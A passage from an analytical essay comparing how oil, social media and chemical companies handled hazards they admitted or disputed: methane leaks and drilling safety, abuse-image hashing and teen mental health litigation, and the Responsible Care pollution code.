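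Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho examined Climate Challenge, a 1995 to 2000 agreement between the Department of Energy and the utilities. Companies that joined at the start were more likely to make real efforts than those that joined later, which were more likely to free ride. Early joiners had also faced more political pressure in their home states, so their efforts may not have reflected stronger beliefs about the climate.

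Oil and gas companies ran similar programmes for methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from wells, pipes and storage tanks. The federal government started one in 1993. In December 2017, 26 companies launched another, the Environmental Partnership, through API. Its members agreed to search for leaks and replace some of the equipment that released gas. The partnership publishes its members' combined results, so outsiders cannot use them to tell which companies are careful.

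Direct measurements suggest that official figures for methane emissions are much too low. Those figures rely heavily on standard estimates for each type of equipment and on company reports. In 2018 Ramón Alvarez and colleagues used ground-level measurements and aircraft surveys to estimate that the American oil and gas industry released 13 million tonnes of methane a year, about 60 per cent more than the government's figure. In 2024 Evan Sherwin and colleagues published results from nearly a million aerial measurements of sites in six producing regions. Emissions there were roughly three times what the government's estimates implied.

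These surveys mostly cover regions rather than companies, so they cannot show whether firms that accepted climate science leaked less. They do make it hard to rely on companies' own figures. An internal BP paper puts methane emissions from the company's oil and gas production business at 115,000 tonnes in 2016 and 104,000 in 2017. If actual emissions were higher than BP's figures by the same 60 per cent, the 2017 total would be about 166,000 tonnes, and the error would be almost six times the reported improvement. BP's own error could be smaller or larger. According to the paper, the company was still testing ways to measure methane.

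### Retreats, and the companies' reply

In 2020 BP promised to produce 40 per cent less oil and gas in 2030 than it had in 2019, which went much further than Browne's target. In 2023 it reduced the planned cut to 25 per cent. In February 2025 it abandoned the cut, announced that it would increase production and reduced its planned spending on low-carbon energy by more than $5 billion a year. In January 2026 it told investors to expect write-downs of $4 billion to $5 billion, mostly on its low-carbon businesses.

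In 2024 Shell weakened its 2030 target for carbon intensity, meaning emissions per unit of energy sold, and dropped its target for 2035. ExxonMobil had never promised to produce less oil, and in December 2025 it cut its planned low-carbon investment by a third, to $20 billion. Mei Li, Gregory Trencher and Jusen Asuka compared BP, Shell, Chevron and ExxonMobil over 2009–2020. They found that the two European companies talked more about climate change and made more pledges, but all four still depended on fossil fuels and spent little on clean energy.

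Oil companies reply that demand and government policy determine how much oil people burn. Browne pointed out in 1997 that the world was using 16 per cent more oil than ten years earlier. A chapter on BP's approach to carbon in a National Academies volume argues that companies "cannot remain viable if they disadvantage themselves economically with respect to their competitors". If BP pumps less oil, other producers will replace at least some of it, so BP bears the cost and the climate gets only part of the benefit. BP's shares had also done worse than its rivals' before it changed course in 2025.

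This explains well why a company that sincerely accepts the danger might do little about it alone, but it is a weaker defence of lobbying against rules that would have bound competitors as well. BP and Shell have supported carbon pricing, but they stayed in API for decades while it fought other climate measures. Demand for fuel also doesn't explain the methane leaks, since leaked gas never reaches a customer. Congress approved a charge on large methane leaks in 2022, but in 2025 it postponed the charge until 2034.

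### The hazard nobody denied

A blowout is an uncontrolled flow of oil or gas up a well. On 20 April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. The explosion killed 11 people, and oil flowed into the sea for nearly three months.

The presidential commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster lists 79 accidents between 1996 and 2009 in which companies lost control of a well in the Gulf of Mexico, or between five and six a year (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011, *Lessons Learned*, the chapter on the industry). Companies drilled thousands of wells in the same period, so the list is better evidence of repeated warnings than of a high failure rate.

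From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. The figures include deaths from causes other than blowouts, so they do not directly measure how well companies prevented blowouts. But the difference is difficult to explain by the danger of the work itself. The commission attributed it to differences in safety culture and regulation.

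BP's record shows that a company can take safety seriously and still neglect the worst danger. It reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999, but in 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. A panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had not distinguished preventing slips and sprains from preventing equipment and process failures. BP rewarded managers for improving the injury rate, which was easy to measure, but the risk of an explosion could grow without affecting that rate.

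After its tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil, Exxon introduced a detailed company-wide system for managing accident risks. The commission called the improvements that Exxon reported impressive. A company's candour about one hazard was a poor guide to how carefully it handled another, since Exxon, the oil company best known for doubting climate science, appears for years to have managed accident risks better than BP, the first to break with the industry and accept that science.

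### API's two jobs

The American Petroleum Institute (API) was the industry's main lobbyist, and it had also long written technical standards for drilling, which the Department of the Interior often adopted as federal regulations. The Deepwater Horizon commission concluded that API's lobbying compromised its standards, because safer practices could cost members money and API regularly resisted rules that would require them. API also set standards by consensus, so they had to be acceptable to companies with weak practices as well as strong ones. Industry officials told the commission that API's safety standards had increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level almost any operator could easily reach.

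When the government adopted a weak voluntary standard, the legal requirement was weak too. Before the disaster, federal rules contained no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or testing the cement, and none for the pressure test that checks whether oil and gas can leak into the well. Mistakes in the cementing and the pressure test contributed to the blowout.

API also spent years opposing a requirement that every company have a complete system for managing safety and environmental risks. It had published a voluntary version in 1993. API accepted that blowouts were dangerous, but it wanted its members to decide what to do about them. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain made companies demonstrate how they would control major hazards, and many operators in the Gulf already worked this way in the North Sea. The United States made safety management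 systems compulsory only after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

### How far the industry copied INPO

The commission recommended that oil companies create a safety institute like INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, to work alongside a stronger regulator. It wanted chief executives to back the institute, and the institute's staff to audit operations with experts on loan from member companies. Companies would report their scores to their boards and insurers, and make their contractors follow the same standards. The commission insisted that the institute be independent of API, which it called "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution".

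Self-regulation was expected to be harder for offshore drilling than it had been for nuclear reactors. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) describes an industry split among operators, drilling contractors and specialist suppliers, with different goals and levels of training. Companies also guarded their technology from competitors and worried that cooperation might break antitrust law. They had less financial reason to watch each other than reactor owners did. The law usually capped a company's liability for damages from an offshore spill at $75 million, excluding cleanup costs. A federal fund, financed by a tax on each barrel of oil, could pay further claims of up to $1 billion per spill. Oil companies, unlike reactor owners, would not be billed after another company's accident. When Congress considered raising the liability cap, smaller operators objected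 that they could not afford the insurance.

In March 2011 the industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety within API. Its members include contractors as well as operators, and they must have their safety management systems audited by outsiders. The Center collects reports of accidents and near misses so that members can learn from them. It also accredits auditors, and federal rules have required operators to use accredited auditors since 2015, so its work supports legal requirements that apply to non-members too.

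The Center provides the outside checking that API's voluntary standard of 1993 lacked, but it meets only part of what the commission asked for. It is not independent of the industry lobby. It publishes results for its members as a group, does not send its own inspectors to rigs as INPO sends teams to reactors, and has no link to an insurer comparable to INPO's. Expelling a company from the Center would not stop it from drilling. The Center's effect on accidents is unclear because the government tightened its own rules and inspections at the same time. In July 2013, a gas well in the Gulf operated by Walter Oil & Gas, one of the companies on the commission's list of earlier accidents, blew out and set a rig on fire, though the crew escaped.

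API continued to lobby on drilling rules, objecting to parts of a 2016 federal regulation on well control and blowout preventers, the giant valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. The Trump administration relaxed the regulation in 2019, and the Biden administration restored some of its requirements in 2023.

In July 2010, soon after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, four of the biggest oil companies committed $1 billion to equipment for containing blown-out wells in deep water. Companies had just seen how expensive such an accident could be, and the spill eventually cost BP more than $60 billion. No oil company has had to pay that much for its contribution to climate change. Blowouts are also cheaper to prevent than emissions, since a company can test the cement in its wells and go on selling oil, whereas most emissions come from burning the oil it sells. These differences could explain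 why companies did more about drilling safety after 2010 than about climate change, whatever they believed about either hazard.

The difference between drilling regulation in the Gulf and the North Sea is hard to explain by what companies believed about the danger. Many of the same companies worked in both places and knew that wells could blow out. North Sea regulators required them to show how they would prevent blowouts, while API helped keep this voluntary in the Gulf for almost two decades.

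## Social media companies on illegal content and on harm to teenagers

The large social media companies admit that people use their platforms to circulate terrorist propaganda and images of child sexual abuse. But they dispute that the design of their products makes teenagers use them compulsively and damages their mental health. The companies have worked together against abuse images since 2006, whereas they have taken most of their steps against compulsive use since 2021.

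### Fingerprints of known files

Platforms find known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints called hashes. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so companies use perceptual hashes, which barely change when someone resizes or lightly edits a picture. The best known is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. The software shrinks a picture to a standard size, removes the colour, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness varies in each part as a list of numbers. When someone uploads a picture, the platform calculates its numbers and compares them with those of known abuse images. A loose standard for what counts as a match catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. Companies exchange only the numbers, so they never have to send each other illegal images.

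Several bodies maintain the lists. The main one in the United States is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse. When Google identifies new abuse images, it gives their hashes to NCMEC so that other companies can find them too, according to its *Transparency Report*. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, added 317,101 images and videos to its list in 2025. A human assessor views and grades every one, according to its *All-time hash data*. The industry's own association is the Tech Coalition, whose *Annual transparency report 2025* covers exchanges of hashes and keywords, and a project to make video hashes work across companies that use different formats.

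*Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) explains that American law requires companies to report abuse images when they become aware of them, but not to look for them. A large company that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time. A company that never scans therefore has little to report. In 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sent NCMEC about 30.6 million reports, while Google sent about 1.5 million and Apple sent 267. Apple had announced a plan to scan users' photos in 2021 but abandoned it the next year after privacy campaigners objected.

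The number of reports reflects how much companies detect more than how much abuse occurs, and many reports are of little use to the police. The Washington Times (2026) reported that eight companies accounted for 17 million reports, 81 per cent of NCMEC's total, and that NCMEC found fault with some of their reports. Hash matching finds only copies of known files, so it misses new images, live video and adults grooming children by message. Platforms also cannot check files inside end-to-end encrypted chats, which Meta made the default on Messenger from December 2023.

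Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared hash database for terrorist material in December 2016 and founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) the next year. American law did not require them to search for such material, but European governments were threatening fines after a series of attacks. By the end of 2024 the database covered 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts, according to GIFCT (2025). The forum also alerts members during attacks that have an online element, which it did seven times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists seven new members that year, including TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat. Two of the platforms most popular with teenagers therefore joined eight years after the forum was founded.

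The 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, exposed the limits of the system. The gunman broadcast the killings on Facebook, and users kept uploading edited versions. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies in the first day, 1.2 million of them during upload, so about 300,000 got through. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) became an independent organisation later that year. Its members still decide for themselves what to remove, and outsiders cannot inspect the database for wrongly included content. Since 2022, European Union law has required platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order.

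### What Meta's researchers found

Much of what outsiders know about Meta's research on teenagers comes from lawsuits and from Frances Haugen, a former product manager who gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal in 2021. One slide from 2019 said that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls, but the figure referred only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies. The research included a survey of about 2,500 British and American teenagers, and some of it relied on only 40 people. Meta replied that on 11 of 12 problems, girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. Among teenagers who had suicidal thoughts, 13 per cent of the British and 6 per cent of the Americans traced them to Instagram. Meta calculated that this group was about 1 per cent of everyone surveyed.

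Those studies asked teenagers what had caused their feelings, and people are often wrong about that. A 2021 survey of about 238,000 Instagram users instead asked what had happened to them in the previous week. Thirteen per cent of those aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances. Arturo Béjar, a former head of safety engineering who had returned as a consultant, sent such findings to Meta's leaders in October 2021.

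Meta came closest to testing whether Facebook caused harm in a 2020 study called Project Mercury. According to court filings by American school districts, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project and later said its method was flawed, because participants who expected Facebook to be bad for them might report feeling better without it. Such experiments do have this weakness. But at least one employee thought the study showed a causal effect, and another compared keeping the result quiet to what tobacco companies had done.

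The school districts also accuse Meta of publishing selectively. In a survey of about 20,000 American Facebook users, researchers classed 3.1 per cent as having a severe problem controlling their use and 55 per cent as having a mild one. The districts say that Meta published only the 3.1 per cent figure. The 55 per cent figure does not show that most users were addicted, because a mild problem could be very minor.

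In a later study of 1,149 teenagers, Meta found that those who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram saw about three times as much content close to promoting eating disorders as other teenagers did (10.5 per cent of what they saw, against 3.3 per cent). Its researchers noted that the study could not show whether the content or the bad feelings came first. Unhappy teenagers may look for such posts, and an algorithm may then supply more of them.

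Meta's executives were more reassuring in public. In March 2021 chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that research showed social apps could have "positive mental health benefits" when people used them to connect. In January 2024 he told the Senate that existing science had not shown that social media caused worse mental health in young people. Adam Mosseri, who heads Instagram, testified in Los Angeles in 2026 that people could use the app too much, but he distinguished this from clinical addiction.

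Zuckerberg's statement about the science was defensible for the average teenager, but it left out what Meta's staff had found about the teenagers most at risk. Exxon's scientists had given their managers precise projections that outside researchers shared, whereas most of Meta's studies could not separate cause from correlation. The documents are therefore good evidence that Meta knew some teenagers were having a bad time on Instagram, but weaker evidence that its leaders privately accepted that Instagram was causing mental illness.

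### What independent researchers disagree about

The mental health of American teenagers has worsened since social media became common. In a federal survey, the share of high-school girls who felt persistently sad or hopeless rose from 36 per cent in 2011 to 57 per cent in 2021. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause. Other researchers reply that many other things changed over those years and that the trend differs in other countries.

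Teenagers who use social media heavily tend to be less happy. A study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 found that those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had about twice the risk of symptoms such as depression and anxiety. But Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being. Depression may also lead teenagers to spend more time online.

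Two large studies published in 2025 followed children for years to see whether heavier social media use or poor mental health comes first, and they reached different conclusions. Jason Nagata and colleagues tracked nearly 12,000 American children from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's social media use rose above its usual level, depressive symptoms tended to increase the following year, but a rise in symptoms did not predict heavier use. Researchers at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 for three school years and found no evidence that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression.

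Experiments are better at establishing cause. In a 2025 paper written with researchers at Meta, Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported paying about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users to leave the platform before the 2020 American election, some for six weeks and the others for one. The longer break improved emotional well-being by 0.06 standard deviations among Facebook users and 0.04 among Instagram users. The Instagram benefit was concentrated among women under 25.

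These effects are small for one person but could matter across a population. If 10 per cent of teenagers score badly enough to need help, and everyone's score improves by 0.06 standard deviations, the share needing help would fall to about 9 per cent, assuming scores are normally distributed. In a population of 20 million teenagers, about 200,000 fewer would need help. However, the participants were adults, and they left while their friends stayed. Teenagers might gain more if a whole school stopped together, or they might lose contact with friends they only have online.

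Reviewers disagree about how to combine the experiments. Christopher Ferguson's 2024 analysis of 27 of them found no reliable effect on mental health. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that he had combined one-day breaks from social media, which might cause something like withdrawal, with breaks of several weeks, which more often helped. In 2023 the Surgeon General warned that nobody could yet call social media sufficiently safe for children. That December, a committee of the National Academies concluded that the research did not show social media causing changes in adolescent health across the population. The Surgeon General and the committee could both be right, since they differ mainly about the burden of proof, as Kehoe and his critics did over leaded gasoline.

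Part of the dispute over social media's effects on teenagers is sincere, whereas the dispute over cigarettes no longer was by 1964. Social media companies have also helped keep the question of harm to teenagers unresolved, since they hold the best data on what teenagers see and do.

### Teen accounts, parental controls and safety ratings

Meta launched Teen Accounts on Instagram in September 2024, while it was still contesting claims that the app harmed teenagers. The accounts are private by default, restrict who can message the user, filter some content and silence notifications at night. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

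In September 2025 Béjar, academics at Northeastern University and New York University, and several campaign groups published tests of 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers. They judged that 8 worked as advertised, 9 reduced harm but had limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer existed. Some of the testers were longstanding critics of Meta. Meta called the report misleading and said that teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content and received less unwanted contact. But outsiders can repeat the tests by setting up their own accounts.

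Parental controls depend on parents using them. The Washington Post reported that fewer than 10 per cent of teenagers on Instagram had turned on parental supervision by the end of 2022. Snap's chief executive told the Senate in 2024 that about 200,000 parents used its controls, when Snapchat had some 20 million teenage users in the United States. Even parents who supervise their teenagers may not make much difference. At the Los Angeles trial, the plaintiff's lawyers presented a survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents that Meta had conducted with the University of Chicago. The survey found little connection between parental supervision and how well teenagers controlled their use.

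In February 2026, as that trial was starting, Meta, TikTok, Snap and several other companies agreed to let an outside panel rate how well they protect teenagers' mental health. The Mental Health Coalition, a non-profit, runs the scheme, called Safe Online Standards. It comes closer to industry self-regulation than Teen Accounts, which one company designed for itself, but the panel relies largely on documents the companies supply.

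| Measure | Cost to companies | Outside checking | Consequences | Effect on the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing hashes of abuse images | Software, reviewers and reports | Outsiders check the lists but not each company's scanning | American fines for failing to report, none for failing to scan | Finds many known copies, but the total amount of abuse is unknown |
| GIFCT database | Staff and technical work | Little public access | Possible loss of membership | Finds known copies, but edited ones get through |
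| Teen Accounts | Some teenage users and viewing time | Critics' tests, which Meta need not accept | None from the industry | Disputed, with most tested features weak |
| Safe Online Standards | Small | Expert panel, mainly using company documents | A poor public rating | Rates protections, not changes in mental health |

By this test, none of the four is fully substantive, but the companies have done much more about abuse images than about compulsive use, as we would expect if they control the hazards they admit. Cost explains the difference just as well. Hardly any advertiser wants to appear beside an abuse image, and a platform loses almost no viewing by removing one. By contrast, six platforms earned nearly $11 billion from advertising to American users under 18 in 2022, according to an estimate by Amanda Raffoul and colleagues at Harvard. The school districts' lawyers say Meta's growth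 team calculated in 2020 that Instagram would lose 1.5 million teenage users a year if it made teenagers' accounts private by default.

The timing of the changes suggests that outside pressure mattered more than any change of belief. In the summer of 2021, shortly before Britain began enforcing a design code for children's services, Instagram made new accounts private by default for users under 16, YouTube turned off autoplay for under-18s, and TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications at night. Meta launched Teen Accounts 11 months after dozens of US states sued it, a week after Australia's prime minister announced plans for a minimum age, and the day before a US House committee considered a children's online safety bill. Meta must have started work before Australia's announcement, but it had faced the lawsuits and the threat of American legislation for much longer.

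### The trials of 2026

Two juries found against the companies in March 2026. On 24 March jurors in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that jurors thought Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and had hidden information about the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. Meta admits in general that such exploitation is a hazard but, in the jury's view, played it down in its own operations, much as Philadelphia Electric's executives had played down hazards at Peach Bottom.

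In August the judge added $567 million to pay for treatment and prevention. He also ordered warnings, limits on AI chatbots and a cap of 90 hours a month, about three hours a day, for New Mexico users under 18. Meta said it would appeal and was confident in its record of protecting teenagers.

On 25 March a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. It assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta ($4.2 million) and 30 per cent to YouTube ($1.8 million). Meta had argued that her difficulties came from a troubled home life. YouTube had argued that it was a video service rather than social media and that she had not used it addictively. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The jurors had to decide whether the platforms were a substantial cause of this woman's suffering, and the platforms could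 be a substantial cause even if their average effect on teenagers is close to zero.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and both companies appealed in July. Meta could easily afford $4.2 million, but Reuters' *What’s the latest in the trials* (2026) reported thousands of similar lawsuits against the four companies. If Meta lost 3,000 of them at $4.2 million each, it would owe $12.6 billion.

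A federal trial of claims by state governments opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Eight days later Meta settled with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) notes that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Meta nevertheless agreed to pay the states about $12 billion over ten years and to change its products.

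*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) sets out the settlement's terms. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide the number of likes, detect underage users more reliably and respond to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor can inspect Meta's systems and raise concerns directly with the states. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to fix it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The states will probably have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents may not learn much from them.

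If its rivals accept similar limits and payments, Meta will owe the states about $5 billion more, its daily limit will fall to one hour, and its night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that teenagers who meet restrictions on one app move to another. This is the free-rider problem, and Meta is in effect offering the states money to solve it. The arrangement also protects Meta from losing users to competitors. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) finds no precedent for a company paying officials a bounty to impose rules on its rivals, and warns that such private deals can avoid the constitutional limits on what states may require by law.

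TikTok settled with Alabama about a month later, agreeing to pay $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with it. Keller considers TikTok's product changes weak compared with Meta's, although some of the wording is identical. A company that settles separately can therefore choose an easier standard, as oil companies could when the American Petroleum Institute wrote rules that everyone had to accept.

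Since then, cases have ended in settlements rather than verdicts. All four companies settled with two teenagers before opening statements in the second Los Angeles trial, which were due in early November (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). The terms are confidential. Later that month, *YouTube Finalizing Multibillion-Dollar Settlement With Schools Over Social Media Addiction Claims* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that YouTube was close to an agreement with school districts across the United States.

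A court can enforce Meta's settlement, so it is not self-regulation. But it shows that a company can accept outside checks and limits on its most valuable young users without conceding that it harmed them. It may also help resolve the dispute over harm, because Meta will share data from consenting users with a new independent research foundation, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

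### Age limits and reluctant compliance

On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to require major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Companies that fail to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million (about US$33 million). Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January. A University of Newcastle study published in the *British Medical Journal* followed 408 adolescents from before the law took effect until three months after. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85 per cent of the under-16s in the study still used restricted platforms. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds.

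About two-thirds of the adolescents had encountered an age check, most often a request to state their age or a photo-based check. Between 15 and 19 per cent said they had used a fake account. Australia's online safety regulator reached a similar result with a sample of more than 4,000. It found that over eight in ten teenagers were still on social media in March and blamed the companies for failing to introduce effective age checks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Most Australian Teens Still on Social Media Three Months After Under-16 Ban* (2026).

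Some teenagers would have kept access however hard the companies tried, since they can borrow a parent's or an older friend's account. But asking a 13-year-old to type in an age resembles the superficial precautions a firm takes when it doubts the danger and expects weak inspection. Companies that had opposed the law could show a large number of closed accounts while keeping many of the users. *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by June the Australian government wanted tougher enforcement. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Turkey were already moving towards similar laws.

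## Chemical makers on toxic releases and on the ozone layer

After a disaster in the 1980s, American chemical makers publicly accepted that their operations could endanger people and wrote one of the best-known codes in any industry. Government data on toxic releases let researchers test whether the code worked. In the same decade DuPont, one of the largest of these companies, still disputed that its chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, would damage the ozone layer. It later changed its position. With these two cases, we can ask whether admitting a hazard is enough to make companies control it, and whether companies admit hazards before or after they come under pressure.

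### Bhopal and Responsible Care

On the night of 2 December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company, but the disaster hurt the whole industry. According to industry polls cited by King and Lenox, favourable opinion of American chemical companies fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40 to 58 per cent.

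Canadian companies wrote a one-page policy called Responsible Care in 1979. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, report that only a dozen members of the Canadian association agreed to sign it in 1983. Some others held back because their lawyers feared that a judge might treat the policy as the standard of care after an accident. Bhopal and a poll showing wide public distrust persuaded the association to make the commitment a condition of membership. The association also hoped to avoid the kind of regulation that was spreading in the United States. The companies knew enough about their hazards to write the policy in 1979, but most committed to it only under pressure.

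The American association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted its own version in October 1989 and required every member to take part. Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergencies and relations with neighbours, pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and the care of products after sale. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment.

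The codes prescribed practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. The association could remove a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled nobody when King and Lenox studied it. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By contrast, INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, could turn to a federal regulator when a company would not listen.

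### Did members pollute less?

Since 1987 American factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the EPA. King and Lenox used the reports of 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, for the years up to 1996. Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, they weighted each of 246 chemicals by the smallest spill that companies had to report by law, giving more weight to those with lower thresholds. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound reporting threshold counted as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound threshold.

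They also had to allow for large plants releasing more than small ones, and for some products being dirtier to make. For each branch of the industry in each year, they estimated the expected emissions E* of a plant with s employees as E* = α + β₁s + β₂s². A plant's score was its actual emissions minus E*, converted to a standard scale, so a positive score meant the plant was dirtier than expected for its size and type. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

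Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members in 1990. This looks like adverse selection, but dirty companies also had more to learn from the programme. The largest and best-known firms were also more likely to join. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join in later years or that clean ones left.

In the main models, members' scores then improved more slowly than non-members' scores. The difference was 0.045 points a year for companies and 0.021 for plants. Both figures were statistically significant but small, since a company's score typically moved by about 0.4 points from one year to the next. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1989, non-members' yearly improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn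 the attention of campaigners and others to the companies outside it.

Members might also have differed from other companies in some lasting way that the data did not capture. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the effect of membership was no longer significant. But this estimate depends on companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, and few did. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about claiming that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement. They are more confident that it did not speed it up. They also note that members may have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

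A later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, followed 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. They thought King and Lenox had relied on poor data about output, since a plant whose production fell by 20 per cent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. They also wanted to separate the effect of membership from a company's reasons for joining, so they used the circumstances of a firm's other plants to help predict whether a plant was in the programme. For example, if Dow faces political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join, and joining makes its Louisiana plant a member too, even though nothing has changed there. If membership works, the Louisiana plant should become cleaner than similar plants whose owners stayed out. The method assumes that improvements in New Jersey do not themselves make cleaning up in Louisiana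 much cheaper.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no reduction in pollution from membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 per cent relative to comparable plants, enough to cancel about a year of the average plant's progress. The result depends heavily on how they matched the plants. In the raw figures, members' pollution fell by 11.8 per cent a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6 per cent for other companies.

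Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents, the hazard that prompted it, than to reduce pollution. In a separate study published in 2013, the same two economists estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about two-thirds. Accidents are rare, so this estimate is less certain than one based on yearly emissions, but the difference is plausible because a company that prevents an explosion saves its own plant, while its neighbours get most of the benefit when it releases less pollution. The companies had acknowledged both dangers, but acknowledgment was apparently not enough when the benefit of reducing the danger went mainly to other people.

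Investors seem to have given the industry credit anyway. The Tuck School of Business reports that after Responsible Care began, an accident at one company hurt other companies' share prices much less than before.

### Who keeps a promise to police itself

Nash describes how the American association tightened its oversight in stages. In 1996 it gave members until the end of 1999 to carry out every practice, and it began giving a board committee the names of companies that lagged. Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure. In 2000 it decided to rank members on parts of their performance and circulate the ranking among them. Since 1994 companies could request an outside review of their management systems, but only about half had done so by July 2000. From 2002 the association moved to compulsory certification by outside auditors. The two studies of pollution end in 1996 and 2001, so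 we cannot tell from them whether certification helped.

The Canadian association introduced outside verification in 1994, and it asked one company to leave for neglecting its duty to consult the public. According to Moffet and colleagues, the association's members cut their emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 per cent between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. Legal limits, compulsory reporting and a government programme also contributed. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much the code contributed, though members and outsiders agreed that it had helped every company improve, not only the leaders.

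Chemical distributors went further than manufacturers in disciplining members. Their American association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to submit their environmental policies for review, and later expelled nine more for refusing site audits. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check the firms that handled their products, so a careless distributor could lose its suppliers. Manufacturers enforced higher standards on their business partners than on each other because they could stop dealing with a distributor more easily than they could punish a fellow member, and the distributor had more to lose.

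In a 2010 study, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined which companies keep a promise to police themselves. They studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had accepted an EPA offer of lower penalties for companies that looked for, reported and corrected their own violations. Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Plants that had made the promise under an explicit threat of penalties were less likely to keep it, perhaps because they mainly wanted the threat to go away.

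Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were also less likely to keep their promises. These plants had made their promises individually to a regulator, so the findings may not apply fully to an industry code. But the findings are discouraging for Responsible Care, which attracted dirtier companies and for years had nobody outside the industry checking whether members complied.

### DuPont disputes the ozone hypothesis

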